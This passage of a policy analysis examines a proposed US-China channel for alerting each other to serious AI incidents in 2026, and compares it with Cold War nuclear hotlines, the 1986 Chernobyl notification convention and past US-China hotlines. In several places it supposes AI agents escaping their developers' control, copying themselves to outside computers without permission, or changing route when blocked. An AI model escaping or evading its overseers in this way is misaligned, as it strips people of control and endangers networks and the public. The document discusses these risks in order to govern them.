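Bessent gave his fullest description of the channel five weeks later, at a New York dinner for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which promotes contact between the two countries. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes his prepared remarks. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel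 for alerting each other to serious incidents.

The September texts had promised only talks on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The speech added an agenda for the talks and some details about the channel. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) both summarise Bessent as saying that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. "Serious" sets a vague threshold, and "promptly" rules out a report that arrives months later.

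The reference to "its models" may be the most useful addition, because it suggests who should send the warning. If an American model escaped its developer's control, Washington would tell Beijing. Under the same rule, the responsibility to warn would also have fallen to Washington in the Moonshot case, since the Chinese data had gone to Claude.

The rule works less well for open-weight models. If a criminal in Brazil downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack an American hospital, Beijing may know nothing about the attack. The phrase also seems to leave out warnings about the other side's models, such as when American testers find a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model.

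Bessent said that either government could send an alert, but did not say that it must. Trump and Xi had agreed in September to set up the channel, but the reported speech does not show that Beijing had accepted a duty to use it. Bessent did not name a point of contact.

He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide. That is a sensible basis for a warning channel, which is most useful to governments that expect disputes. But the speech gave only the American account, to an American organisation, and did not commit Beijing to any of the details.

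Reports of the dinner differ on whether the US and China had begun their dialogue on AI. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, wrote for Xinhua that Bessent had said the two countries were "currently establishing" a dialogue. Anadolu and Newsroom America both reported that he said it had begun. The two governments' September texts had differed in the same way. Shi and Liu do not mention the alert channel.

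*贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), reported that Washington hoped to build a risk-reporting channel with China and exchange testing standards. Xie Feng, China's ambassador, spoke at the same dinner as Bessent. In Phoenix's account, he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture but did not take up Bessent's offer.

AI was a small part of the evening. Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, reported the speech for the Associated Press without mentioning AI. He also described a video call the week before between Greer and He Lifeng, two of the officials who had discussed the mechanism in September. Greer's office said he had pressed for action on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. According to Xinhua, the Chinese side complained about American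 trade restrictions. Neither summary, as Sedensky reports them, mentioned who would answer an AI alert.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting was friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. The two leaders talked about AI, and afterwards Trump, the Chinese government and Bessent each described a different result.

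Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo aggregates other outlets' news, so its wording deserves some caution, but its account is consistent with Thorbecke's.

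The word "joint" was new for Trump, who in September had called the US Justice Department his guardrail and said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. But his view of regulation had not changed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Trump did not say what kind of guardrail he had in mind. Options other than regulation could include an incident channel, a voluntary test or a promise between presidents.

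China's account contains one sentence on AI. In Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi said that the two countries should step up contacts and coordination, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report presents this as Xi's view and does not say that Trump accepted it. The English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does state that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Officials could put the incident channel into that plan, though neither government has said it will.

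Xi's sentence also repeated a request for human control of AI that he had made at the White House two months earlier. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) had used the phrase as its headline. Bessent's line about human judgment was similar, and both governments now endorse the principle. Neither has said how anyone would check whether the other follows it.

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

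Those are two different promises. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because the crew could not react in time. A ban on any military decision without a human would seem to cover such guns, while a ban limited to major actions would not. Bessent used the narrower version again later in the interview, so he probably meant that one. He did not explain what makes an action major, or what a person must do to count as involved.

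Even the narrow version would go beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the White House published that statement, while the evidence for the new understanding is a television interview that a finance minister gave. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

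Thorbecke calls it "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". That seems a little harsh, since armed forces have real reasons to automate conventional weapons and an agreed limit would require them to give something up. But her criticism is fair as long as Beijing has not confirmed the limit.

The armed forces, which would have to apply such an understanding, were holding separate talks. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft, and agreed on an agenda for their 2027 working group. The article names the mechanism for these talks but does not mention AI. Neither government had published as much detail about the AI dialogue.

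### Whether the promised exchange took place

It is unclear whether officials held the AI exchange that both governments had promised for November. Before the summit, Phoenix reported that Bessent had said the American side would focus on superintelligence in its talks with China during the APEC meeting. On 1 December, Thorbecke wrote that consequential AI safety talks "were supposed to take place" alongside the presidents' meeting. For the outcome, she cited China's sentence about human control, but that sentence records what Xi said to Trump and is not evidence that officials met separately. Neither Thorbecke nor the AsiaOne report names participants or an agenda.

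The two governments may have treated the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, was in Shenzhen. Beijing had already counted a discussion within September's trade talks as a first AI dialogue, so it could count this one too. Each government could then say it had kept its promise. But two presidents at a summit are unlikely to settle which office receives an alert at night or how soon it must reply.

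Even less is known about the incident channel. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up. After Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the understanding on military AI was among the trip's major achievements, but the AsiaOne report of that interview does not mention the channel. If it had opened that week, he would have had good reason to announce it. The omission doesn't prove that the channel hadn't opened, because governments sometimes keep such arrangements confidential, and one could have notified the other in secret. But by early December neither government appeared to have named a point of contact, defined a trigger or reported using the channel.

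The November meeting in Shenzhen was disappointing by the two tests from the Brookings discussion. The presidents had kept AI on their agenda, but the dialogue had no public timetable and the channel had no public procedure. Chan had thought both goals feasible, and the meeting did not prove him wrong. The officials who could have worked on them were also managing a trade dispute, which they did not resolve either. Before the trip, American officials had said there would be no announcement from the Board of Trade.

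### New chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

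Beijing did not cancel the meeting, and Xi still called for more coordination on AI, so new controls do not automatically end talks about risk. Bessent went further, saying that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right about that understanding, but neither side has yet had to act on it. Notifications are more vulnerable to competition because each one gives the other government information it could use.

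Suppose a Chinese laboratory is testing an agent on Nvidia chips rented from a data centre in Malaysia that lacks the new licence, and the agent escapes. To give Washington a useful warning, Beijing would have to say where the agent had been running, which would expose the breach of American rules. The laboratory would probably then lose access to the chips. Such accidents were already embarrassing to disclose, and the rule adds a commercial reason to keep quiet about them.

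Bessent's argument for competition creates a similar problem. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had caused serious harm, it would provide evidence for that argument, and perhaps for the next round of export controls. The two governments could ease this concern by promising not to use notifications to justify sanctions, but neither of the September texts contains such a promise.

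Like MacCarthy and Schonander, Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wanted to keep the risk talks separate from the economic contest. Her limited goal was for each side to understand what the other feared, and how it was managing the danger, well enough that suspicion would not become an excuse for reckless acceleration. She also reported a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. The timing of the chip rule must have made that warning more persuasive in Beijing.

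The law professor Peter Salib would deliberately link trade to an AI deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement on pacing (a joint limit on the speed of AI development) if it leaves China permanently in second place. Salib concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

Pressure may be necessary for a pacing agreement, which requires each country to give up a chance of winning. It suits a notification mechanism much less well. Warning the other country about an accident does not change which country is ahead, so governments have less reason to resist. Threats also cannot make a government candid. A government that signed under pressure could do what it had promised and still report as little as possible.

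Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 9 percent in May, according to China Daily. The narrower gap makes both governments less willing to slow down. It also gives each a stronger interest in hearing about the other's accidents, because an accident in either country could involve a model near the frontier.

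### China's growing concern about loss of control

While the talks made little visible progress, Chinese institutions were writing more openly about the dangers of AI. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Sheehan, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

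Only two months earlier, the Foreign Ministry had responded to American executives' warnings by complaining of "fear-mongering". The essay in the party journal makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to raise, and it was the kind of approval from above that Chan had said the talks needed. It is not government policy, however, and does not oblige any official to send Washington a warning.

Thorbecke notes in a December column that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Beijing released in September, explicitly added the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Thorbecke also gives a less idealistic explanation for Beijing's concern, that a party so intent on control has little reason to tolerate machines that might weaken its grip.

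Chinese companies were also starting to look harder for problems. One analysis that Thorbecke cites found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases up to mid-September 2026. Since then, Tencent has issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned a third party to examine whether one of its systems could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

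This work matters for the incident channel because Beijing cannot report an accident that nobody in China has noticed. It could also help with the missing definition. According to Thorbecke, a safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of a loss of control were already present and measurable. If both governments accepted such measurements, they could use them to define what triggers a notification, such as an agent copying itself to an outside computer without permission. A trigger like this would be easier to apply than Bessent's word "serious".

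The two sides can agree about the danger and still disagree about where to discuss it. *Qiushi* framed the problem as one of global governance, an approach the Trump administration rejects. A channel between the two governments is one of the few arrangements that fit both positions, which may explain why the idea lasted through the autumn even though neither side had visibly built the channel.

Trump and Xi should have another opportunity to discuss AI in mid-December, when they expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. They also appear to be leaving the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce until that meeting, so negotiators will again have to divide their time between AI and trade.

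## Nuclear hotlines and accident notification treaties

Greer likened the incident channel to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin, a comparison that was already common. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American newspaper story from May, reports that in 2023 Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, "a red phone for AI". Four people who attended the Geneva talks in 2024 said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The day before Bessent announced his proposal, the headline of El Plural's *De Moscú-Washington a Pekín-Washington* (2026) said that AI was starting to need its own red telephone. Two days after the announcement, Gazete Oksijen's *Axios yazdı* (2026) relayed an Axios story that used the same image, and ChinaTechNews later called the agreed channel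 "nuclear-hotline-style" in a headline.

Specialists had drawn the comparison more carefully. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Jiang wanted a military hotline for AI incidents. Like Xiao, he feared that a government might mistake another country's automated response for an attack. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

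Of the several nuclear arrangements between Washington and Moscow, the hotline is the least like a notification mechanism. Later agreements added duties to notify, offices to handle the notifications, and standard message formats.

### The 1963 memorandum

The US and Soviet governments had both proposed faster communication between leaders before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the crisis made it urgent. On 20 June 1963, they signed an agreement in Geneva to set up a direct link. According to the Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the link used teletype machines, not telephones, to print coded written messages. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and each side gave the other four sets of equipment that could print the sender's alphabet. The cable ran through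 London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

The 1963 hotline was for use in a "time of emergency", a term deliberately left broad. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department history, the United States wrote in a December 1962 working paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list every situation in advance. It gave the example of a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

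The points of contact were the two heads of government, and each government had to deliver incoming messages to its leader promptly. The memorandum did not set a deadline for sending messages, specify what they had to contain or require a reply.

During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the United States used the hotline to prevent Moscow from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier that carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without his message, Soviet forces could have seen the aircraft but not known their purpose.

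An emergency channel can evidently work without a definition of an emergency, as the 1963 memorandum shows, and this is a partial defence of the September 2026 texts. But the 1963 negotiators, who left the content of messages open, specified the equipment down to the spare parts. The September texts specify neither the messages nor the equipment. The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the signing, and there is no visible sign that the incident channel is moving as quickly.

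### The 1971 agreement

Eight years later, the two governments added a duty to use the link. The accord grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which a special working group dealt with how to exchange information after a nuclear incident. The text, in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, has three main triggers:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon
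- unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems
- a planned missile launch beyond national territory in the direction of the other country

The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents requires each government to notify the other "immediately" of a possible accidental or unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon, or if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference, but only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. It also requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond national territory in the other country's direction. Urgent messages go mainly over the existing hotline, so the agreement did not create a new point of contact. It does not prescribe what a message must contain. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either government may ask the other for information,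 but the agreement does not oblige the other to answer.

The government that has had the accident largely decides whether the condition about nuclear war is met. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early warning system falsely reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. The event seems close to what the second trigger was meant to cover, but Moscow kept it secret, and the outside world learned of it only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

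Soviet officials could have argued that the risk had passed once Petrov dismissed the alarm, and a notice would have revealed to Washington that Soviet warning satellites were unreliable. An AI company that has shut down an escaped model, or the government it reports to, could withhold notice for the same reasons. A requirement to notify "immediately" does not prevent this if the sender also decides whether there was anything to report.

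### The 1987 centres

The next agreement moved routine messages from leaders to permanent offices. In 1983 a working group led by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centres that would watch for possible nuclear incidents around the clock and help manage crises, including nuclear terrorism. Under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, signed on 15 September 1987, the centres instead mainly exchange information that other agreements require, and they have no crisis management role.

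Washington put its nuclear risk reduction centre in the State Department, while Moscow put its own in the Defence Ministry. This is encouraging for the AI incident channel, because the American and Chinese offices will need to reach each other but need not be in equivalent ministries. Baptista and Chen point out that AI is a formal responsibility of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, whereas Washington divides it among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

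A list sets out which events trigger a notice. It began with two kinds of ballistic missile launch, and the governments could add to it as they signed new agreements. They also had to agree on the scope and format of each message. The agreement behind each notice sets its deadline. A 1988 accord, for example, required at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any strategic missile launch. Earlier agreements had covered only some of these launches, according to the U.S. State Department's history of the accord.

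The 1987 agreement creates no general duty to answer a message. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that, in practice, staff on each side check every two hours that someone is at the other end. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. The two sides later exchanged more than 25,000 under New START alone, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons.

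That routine was useful on 11 September 2001, when the United States had raised the alert level of its forces and the usual military link from the Pentagon was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". No treaty required the message, but the agreement lets either side send additional messages as a display of good will. Armitage could send this one within hours because the office, the line and the staff already existed.

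In 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket. The notice, which did not go through the centres, met Norway's obligation but never reached the Defence Ministry or the radar operators. When Russian radar detected the rocket, the strategic forces went on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate their nuclear briefcases.

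Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the warning would have arrived if Norway had been able to send it to the Russian centre. This is plausible, but nobody has established why the message went astray. They also admit there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental war. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she has reason to think well of the system. The 1995 case more clearly shows that a warning sent to a government may not reach the people who need it. If Beijing sent an AI warning to Bessent's Treasury, it would still have to reach whoever was watching the affected network.

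The centres have also outlasted some of the agreements they served. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but both sides said they would keep announcing missile launches, and their operators continued to test the line.

### Chernobyl

The closest precedent to Bessent's proposal concerns accidents at nuclear power stations. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat on Sunday afternoon but did not tell the public or foreign governments what had happened.

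On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The managers first suspected their own reactors and sent most of the staff home. Measurements elsewhere in Sweden soon showed that the contamination had come from outside the plant. The mixture of radioactive substances indicated a damaged reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind direction suggested that it was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident.

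Soviet television announced the accident at about 9 that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. The statement, a few sentences long, named the plant and mentioned damage to one reactor, help for the victims and a government inquiry. It did not include when the accident had happened or how much radiation had escaped. By then Swedish scientists had worked out the type of accident and its rough direction without Soviet help, but they had lost two days in which they could have prepared.

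### The 1986 convention

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. China and the United States both signed it the day it was adopted and later became parties, so each already has a duty to warn the other of certain nuclear accidents. The convention has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency.

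The *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986) requires countries to report certain nuclear accidents. The duty applies when an accident at a listed type of facility or activity releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another country's radiological safety. The list includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located". The treaty sets no numerical threshold, so the reporting country must judge what could matter. Countries may choose to report other nuclear accidents.

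Each country must name a point of contact that is always available. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation, keeps the list of contacts and can pass on messages. The treaty requires a country to send a short notice of the accident, its nature, time and place "forthwith", without waiting for an investigation. The country must then "promptly" send details that help other countries protect people.

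If an affected country asks for more information, the country that had the accident must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. A country that receives the warning does not have to acknowledge it.

The table below shows what the Soviet Union could have reported on the evening of 27 April 1986 if the convention had existed. The left-hand column abridges the eight items in Article 5.

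| Required information | Possible Soviet message |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | 1.23 a.m. on 26 April, Chernobyl; explosion and fire |
| Facility or activity | Reactor 4 of a nuclear power station |
| Assumed or established cause, and likely development | Assumed: power surge during a safety test; fire continuing |
| Character of the release | Gases and particles, including iodine and caesium; quantity unknown; plume rising more than 1,000 metres |
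| Weather and water conditions | Wind carrying material north-west, towards Scandinavia |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Radiation readings from Pripyat |
| Protective measures outside the site | Evacuation of almost 50,000 people began this afternoon |
| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Will continue until crews control the fire; duration unknown |

Several entries are guesses or left blank. The convention allows this, because it requires only data "as then available", with updates at suitable intervals. Even so, Swedish officials could have used the message at once. They could have estimated when the cloud would arrive from the wind and the height of the plume, and the mention of iodine would have been reason to keep dairy cows off the grass. Monday's television statement covered the second entry and a little of the first.

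Defining what a notification must contain does not guarantee that a government will send one. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. French and German scientists traced it to the southern Urals region, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country reported one under the convention. The amounts were harmless in Europe, so a government could have argued that the convention did not require notification. Neighbouring countries still learned from the detectors that something had happened.

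### How AI incidents differ

Recipients can often check nuclear notices using radiation detectors and satellites that spot missile launches, which makes the notices easier to trust. An AI incident may leave no such evidence. The Swedish scientists could identify a reactor from its debris, but investigators of a cyberattack have no comparably reliable way to identify the AI model involved or to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

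Nuclear reactors differ from AI models mainly in that each reactor has a licence, a fixed address and an operator who must tell the regulator about an emergency. In the United States, the operator must do so within one hour of declaring the emergency. The difference is not one of ownership, since private companies own most American reactors and the 1986 convention explicitly covers companies under a government's jurisdiction. The Trump administration has no comparable licensing system for AI models. China has more rules to build on, but a Chinese company that fears punishment may still hide an accident from its government.

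Downloaded models are even harder to cover. The nuclear convention requires the country where an accident happened to report it. Under the same rule, if a company in Jakarta lost control of a Chinese open-weight model, Indonesia would have to report it, but Indonesia is not part of the incident channel.

Much of the information that countries report under the 1986 convention would nevertheless be useful in an AI incident. A government could report when an agent escaped, which company ran it, the assumed cause, the systems it had reached and the steps taken to contain it. Containment would be the difficult part to report, because an AI agent may change its route when someone blocks it, whereas meteorologists can forecast where a radioactive cloud will go. An honest description of how the agent broke in could also teach the recipient to do the same. The convention lets a country provide information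 in confidence, but that offers little protection when the recipient is a rival.

### Replies from those who find the comparison useful

Jiang treats the problem of attribution as a reason for having a channel. Chinese officials may need Washington to explain an incident because they cannot always tell an American accident from an American attack. This argument is convincing for incidents that the other side has already noticed, as Soviet forces had noticed the American aircraft in 1967. It applies less to accidents that only the responsible government knows about.

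In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) accepts that the arrangement has no verification or enforcement but objects to judging it as arms control. She compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and so reduced the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, the channel could be worth having even if it did not slow anyone's AI development. Lonergan also says that today's politics and the nature of AI create new difficulties, so she does not expect the old measures to transfer unchanged.

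In 2013 the United States and Russia began using their nuclear centres to exchange notices about cyber incidents, which are almost as hard to attribute as AI incidents. The American centre also shares information on who was behind cyberattacks with other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and first did so after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. This shows that governments can exchange notices about events that are not visible from space. It is weaker evidence that they will admit to incidents they caused, because Washington was reporting an attack it had suffered and blamed on Russia.

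Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment defended the American proposal as "a productive first step" in an Al Jazeera article carried by the Dominican Republic Post, *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). President Kennedy (1963) described the original hotline similarly, as "limited but practical", and hoped that larger agreements would follow. They did, but the duty to notify took eight years and the staffed centres another sixteen. AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so at a similar pace the two governments would end up with rules for models long out of use.

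The history also appeals less to Beijing than to Washington. Mark Beall, an American who favours an AI deal, recalls in QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that he told a counterpart in Beijing how long the two superpowers had taken to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. A Chinese official who has to defend the channel at home may prefer a different precedent, even though Soviet notifications did not cause the Soviet collapse.

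Gottemoeller and Zhukov point to China's agreement with Russia, under which the two countries notify each other of ballistic missile launches. They warn that Chinese officials are not used to exchanging routine messages without constant supervision from their superiors, and calls on existing lines between Washington and Beijing have gone unanswered. They propose agreeing on the form of each notice beforehand, so that the officer on duty already has permission to send it and no senior official has to pick up the phone.

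## US–China hotlines and the calls that went unanswered

Washington and Beijing have set up at least four hotlines since 1998. Freeman and McFarland (2026) argue in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Chinese officials readily negotiate them but seldom use them in a crisis. If Beijing handled AI alerts the same way, even a well-drafted notification procedure would be of little use.

### Who is on each line

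The oldest line connects the two presidents. According to Pacific Forum (2022), President Bill Clinton said at a press conference with Jiang Zemin that the line would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice". The two countries' foreign ministers announced the agreement in April 1998. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the line as a response to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96.

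The Defence Telephone Link, agreed in February 2008, connects the Pentagon with China's defence ministry. President George W. Bush had to raise it with President Hu Jintao himself in September 2007 to move the talks along, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains that one side requests an encrypted call between senior officials and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, though they may talk sooner if both want to. The two sides added video in 2015, and they also chose the link to notify each other of major military activities.

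The cybercrime hotline followed an agreement on hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. Officials meeting in Washington that December agreed to set it up to help investigators coordinate cases, Fortune (2015) reported, and it began in 2016. The Justice and Homeland Security departments led for the United States and the Ministry of Public Security for China. Of the hotlines, this one's subject is the closest to AI incidents because it concerns software and private criminals, but little public evidence shows how well it worked. RSIS also counts a hotline for space.

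### The collision of April 2001

At 9.07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided about 100 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American aircraft landed at a military base on the island, where Chinese forces detained its crew of 24.

The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, told The Wire China (2026) that he tried to telephone the Foreign Ministry, but it was not accepting his calls. Neither president used the hotline between them, which was then three years old. At 3 p.m., still without a reply, the US Pacific Command published a statement asking for the return of the aircraft and crew. Tang (2009), China's foreign minister at the time, complains in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* that the statement did not mention the Chinese pilot.

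Prueher remembers the ministry urgently summoning him at about 9 p.m. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who helped manage the crisis, puts the meeting at 7 p.m. in an oral history published by ADST (2016), an American association that records diplomats' memories. The silence therefore lasted ten to twelve hours, not the 24 that Pacific Forum gives.

Much of the delay seems to have come from confusion. Johnson says that the Foreign Ministry was empty on a Sunday morning, that the government apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre, and that most senior leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Dennis Blair, who headed the Pacific Command, learned at a seminar in Beijing several years later that officials on Hainan had sent the capital five different reports of the collision, including one each from the navy, the army, the Communist Party and the governor.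 Chinese participants told him that the government hadn't worked out what to do.

Once the two sides were talking, the Americans found that the Foreign Ministry could not speak for the armed forces. The ministry had said US officials could see the crew on the second day, but the military on Hainan made them wait until late on the third. The crew flew home on 12 April, after Prueher signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission.

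Tang says it was the Americans who ignored messages. He writes that American surveillance flights had become more frequent and come closer to China since the second half of 2000, and that Beijing had protested many times through many channels, but the Americans were "deaf to our appeals". He says the EP-3 caused the collision by turning suddenly, while the Americans say the fighter pilot misjudged a dangerous manoeuvre.

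Blair had also sent a warning through the American defence attaché in Beijing, who told the Chinese military a few weeks before the collision that its pilots were flying dangerously close and that somebody would get hurt. Blair never found out whether the message went beyond that meeting. Each government had therefore warned the other of the danger beforehand, with no visible effect.

### The balloon of February 2023

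At 2.39 p.m. Washington time on Saturday 4 February 2023 (3.39 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing), an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the defence link, but Wei declined.

China's defence ministry said on Thursday that China had refused the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and had seriously violated international norms by shooting the balloon down. Beijing maintained that the balloon was a civilian craft for weather research, while Washington said it was for spying. Freeman and McFarland write that American officials had thought the link existed for exactly this kind of case.

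Beijing received Austin's request for a call and turned it down, though The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* describes the call as unanswered. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, says in the second part of The Wire China's series that President Joe Biden also asked for contact with Xi many times during the affair and never got it. A duty officer and a reliable report from Hainan might have shortened the silence in 2001, but neither would have made a difference in 2023 because the Chinese leadership had decided not to talk.

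### Why Chinese officials stay silent

Calls go unanswered partly because few Chinese officials have the authority to speak. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When an American raised anything sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but "Nothing would happen." Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who talks to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence, and so waits for a decision from the top, which may take days. Chinese contacts likewise told Wilder that their system "does not allow for that kind of free play".

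Beijing also objects to hotlines on principle. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Chinese leaders want them to leave. A hotline would make these operations less dangerous, which Beijing thinks would make it easier for Washington to continue them. Chinese strategists compare this to giving seatbelts to speeding drivers. Michael Green, who advised two American presidents on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese are wary of anything that might normalise what they regard as provocation.

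Chinese scholars add that the Cold War comparison doesn't fit. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that China lacks the military parity with the United States that the Soviet Union had, so it cannot be as open as the United States when negotiating such arrangements. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. China's official position is that the root cause of instability is Washington's failure to respect China's political system and core interests, and that crisis lines distract from this.

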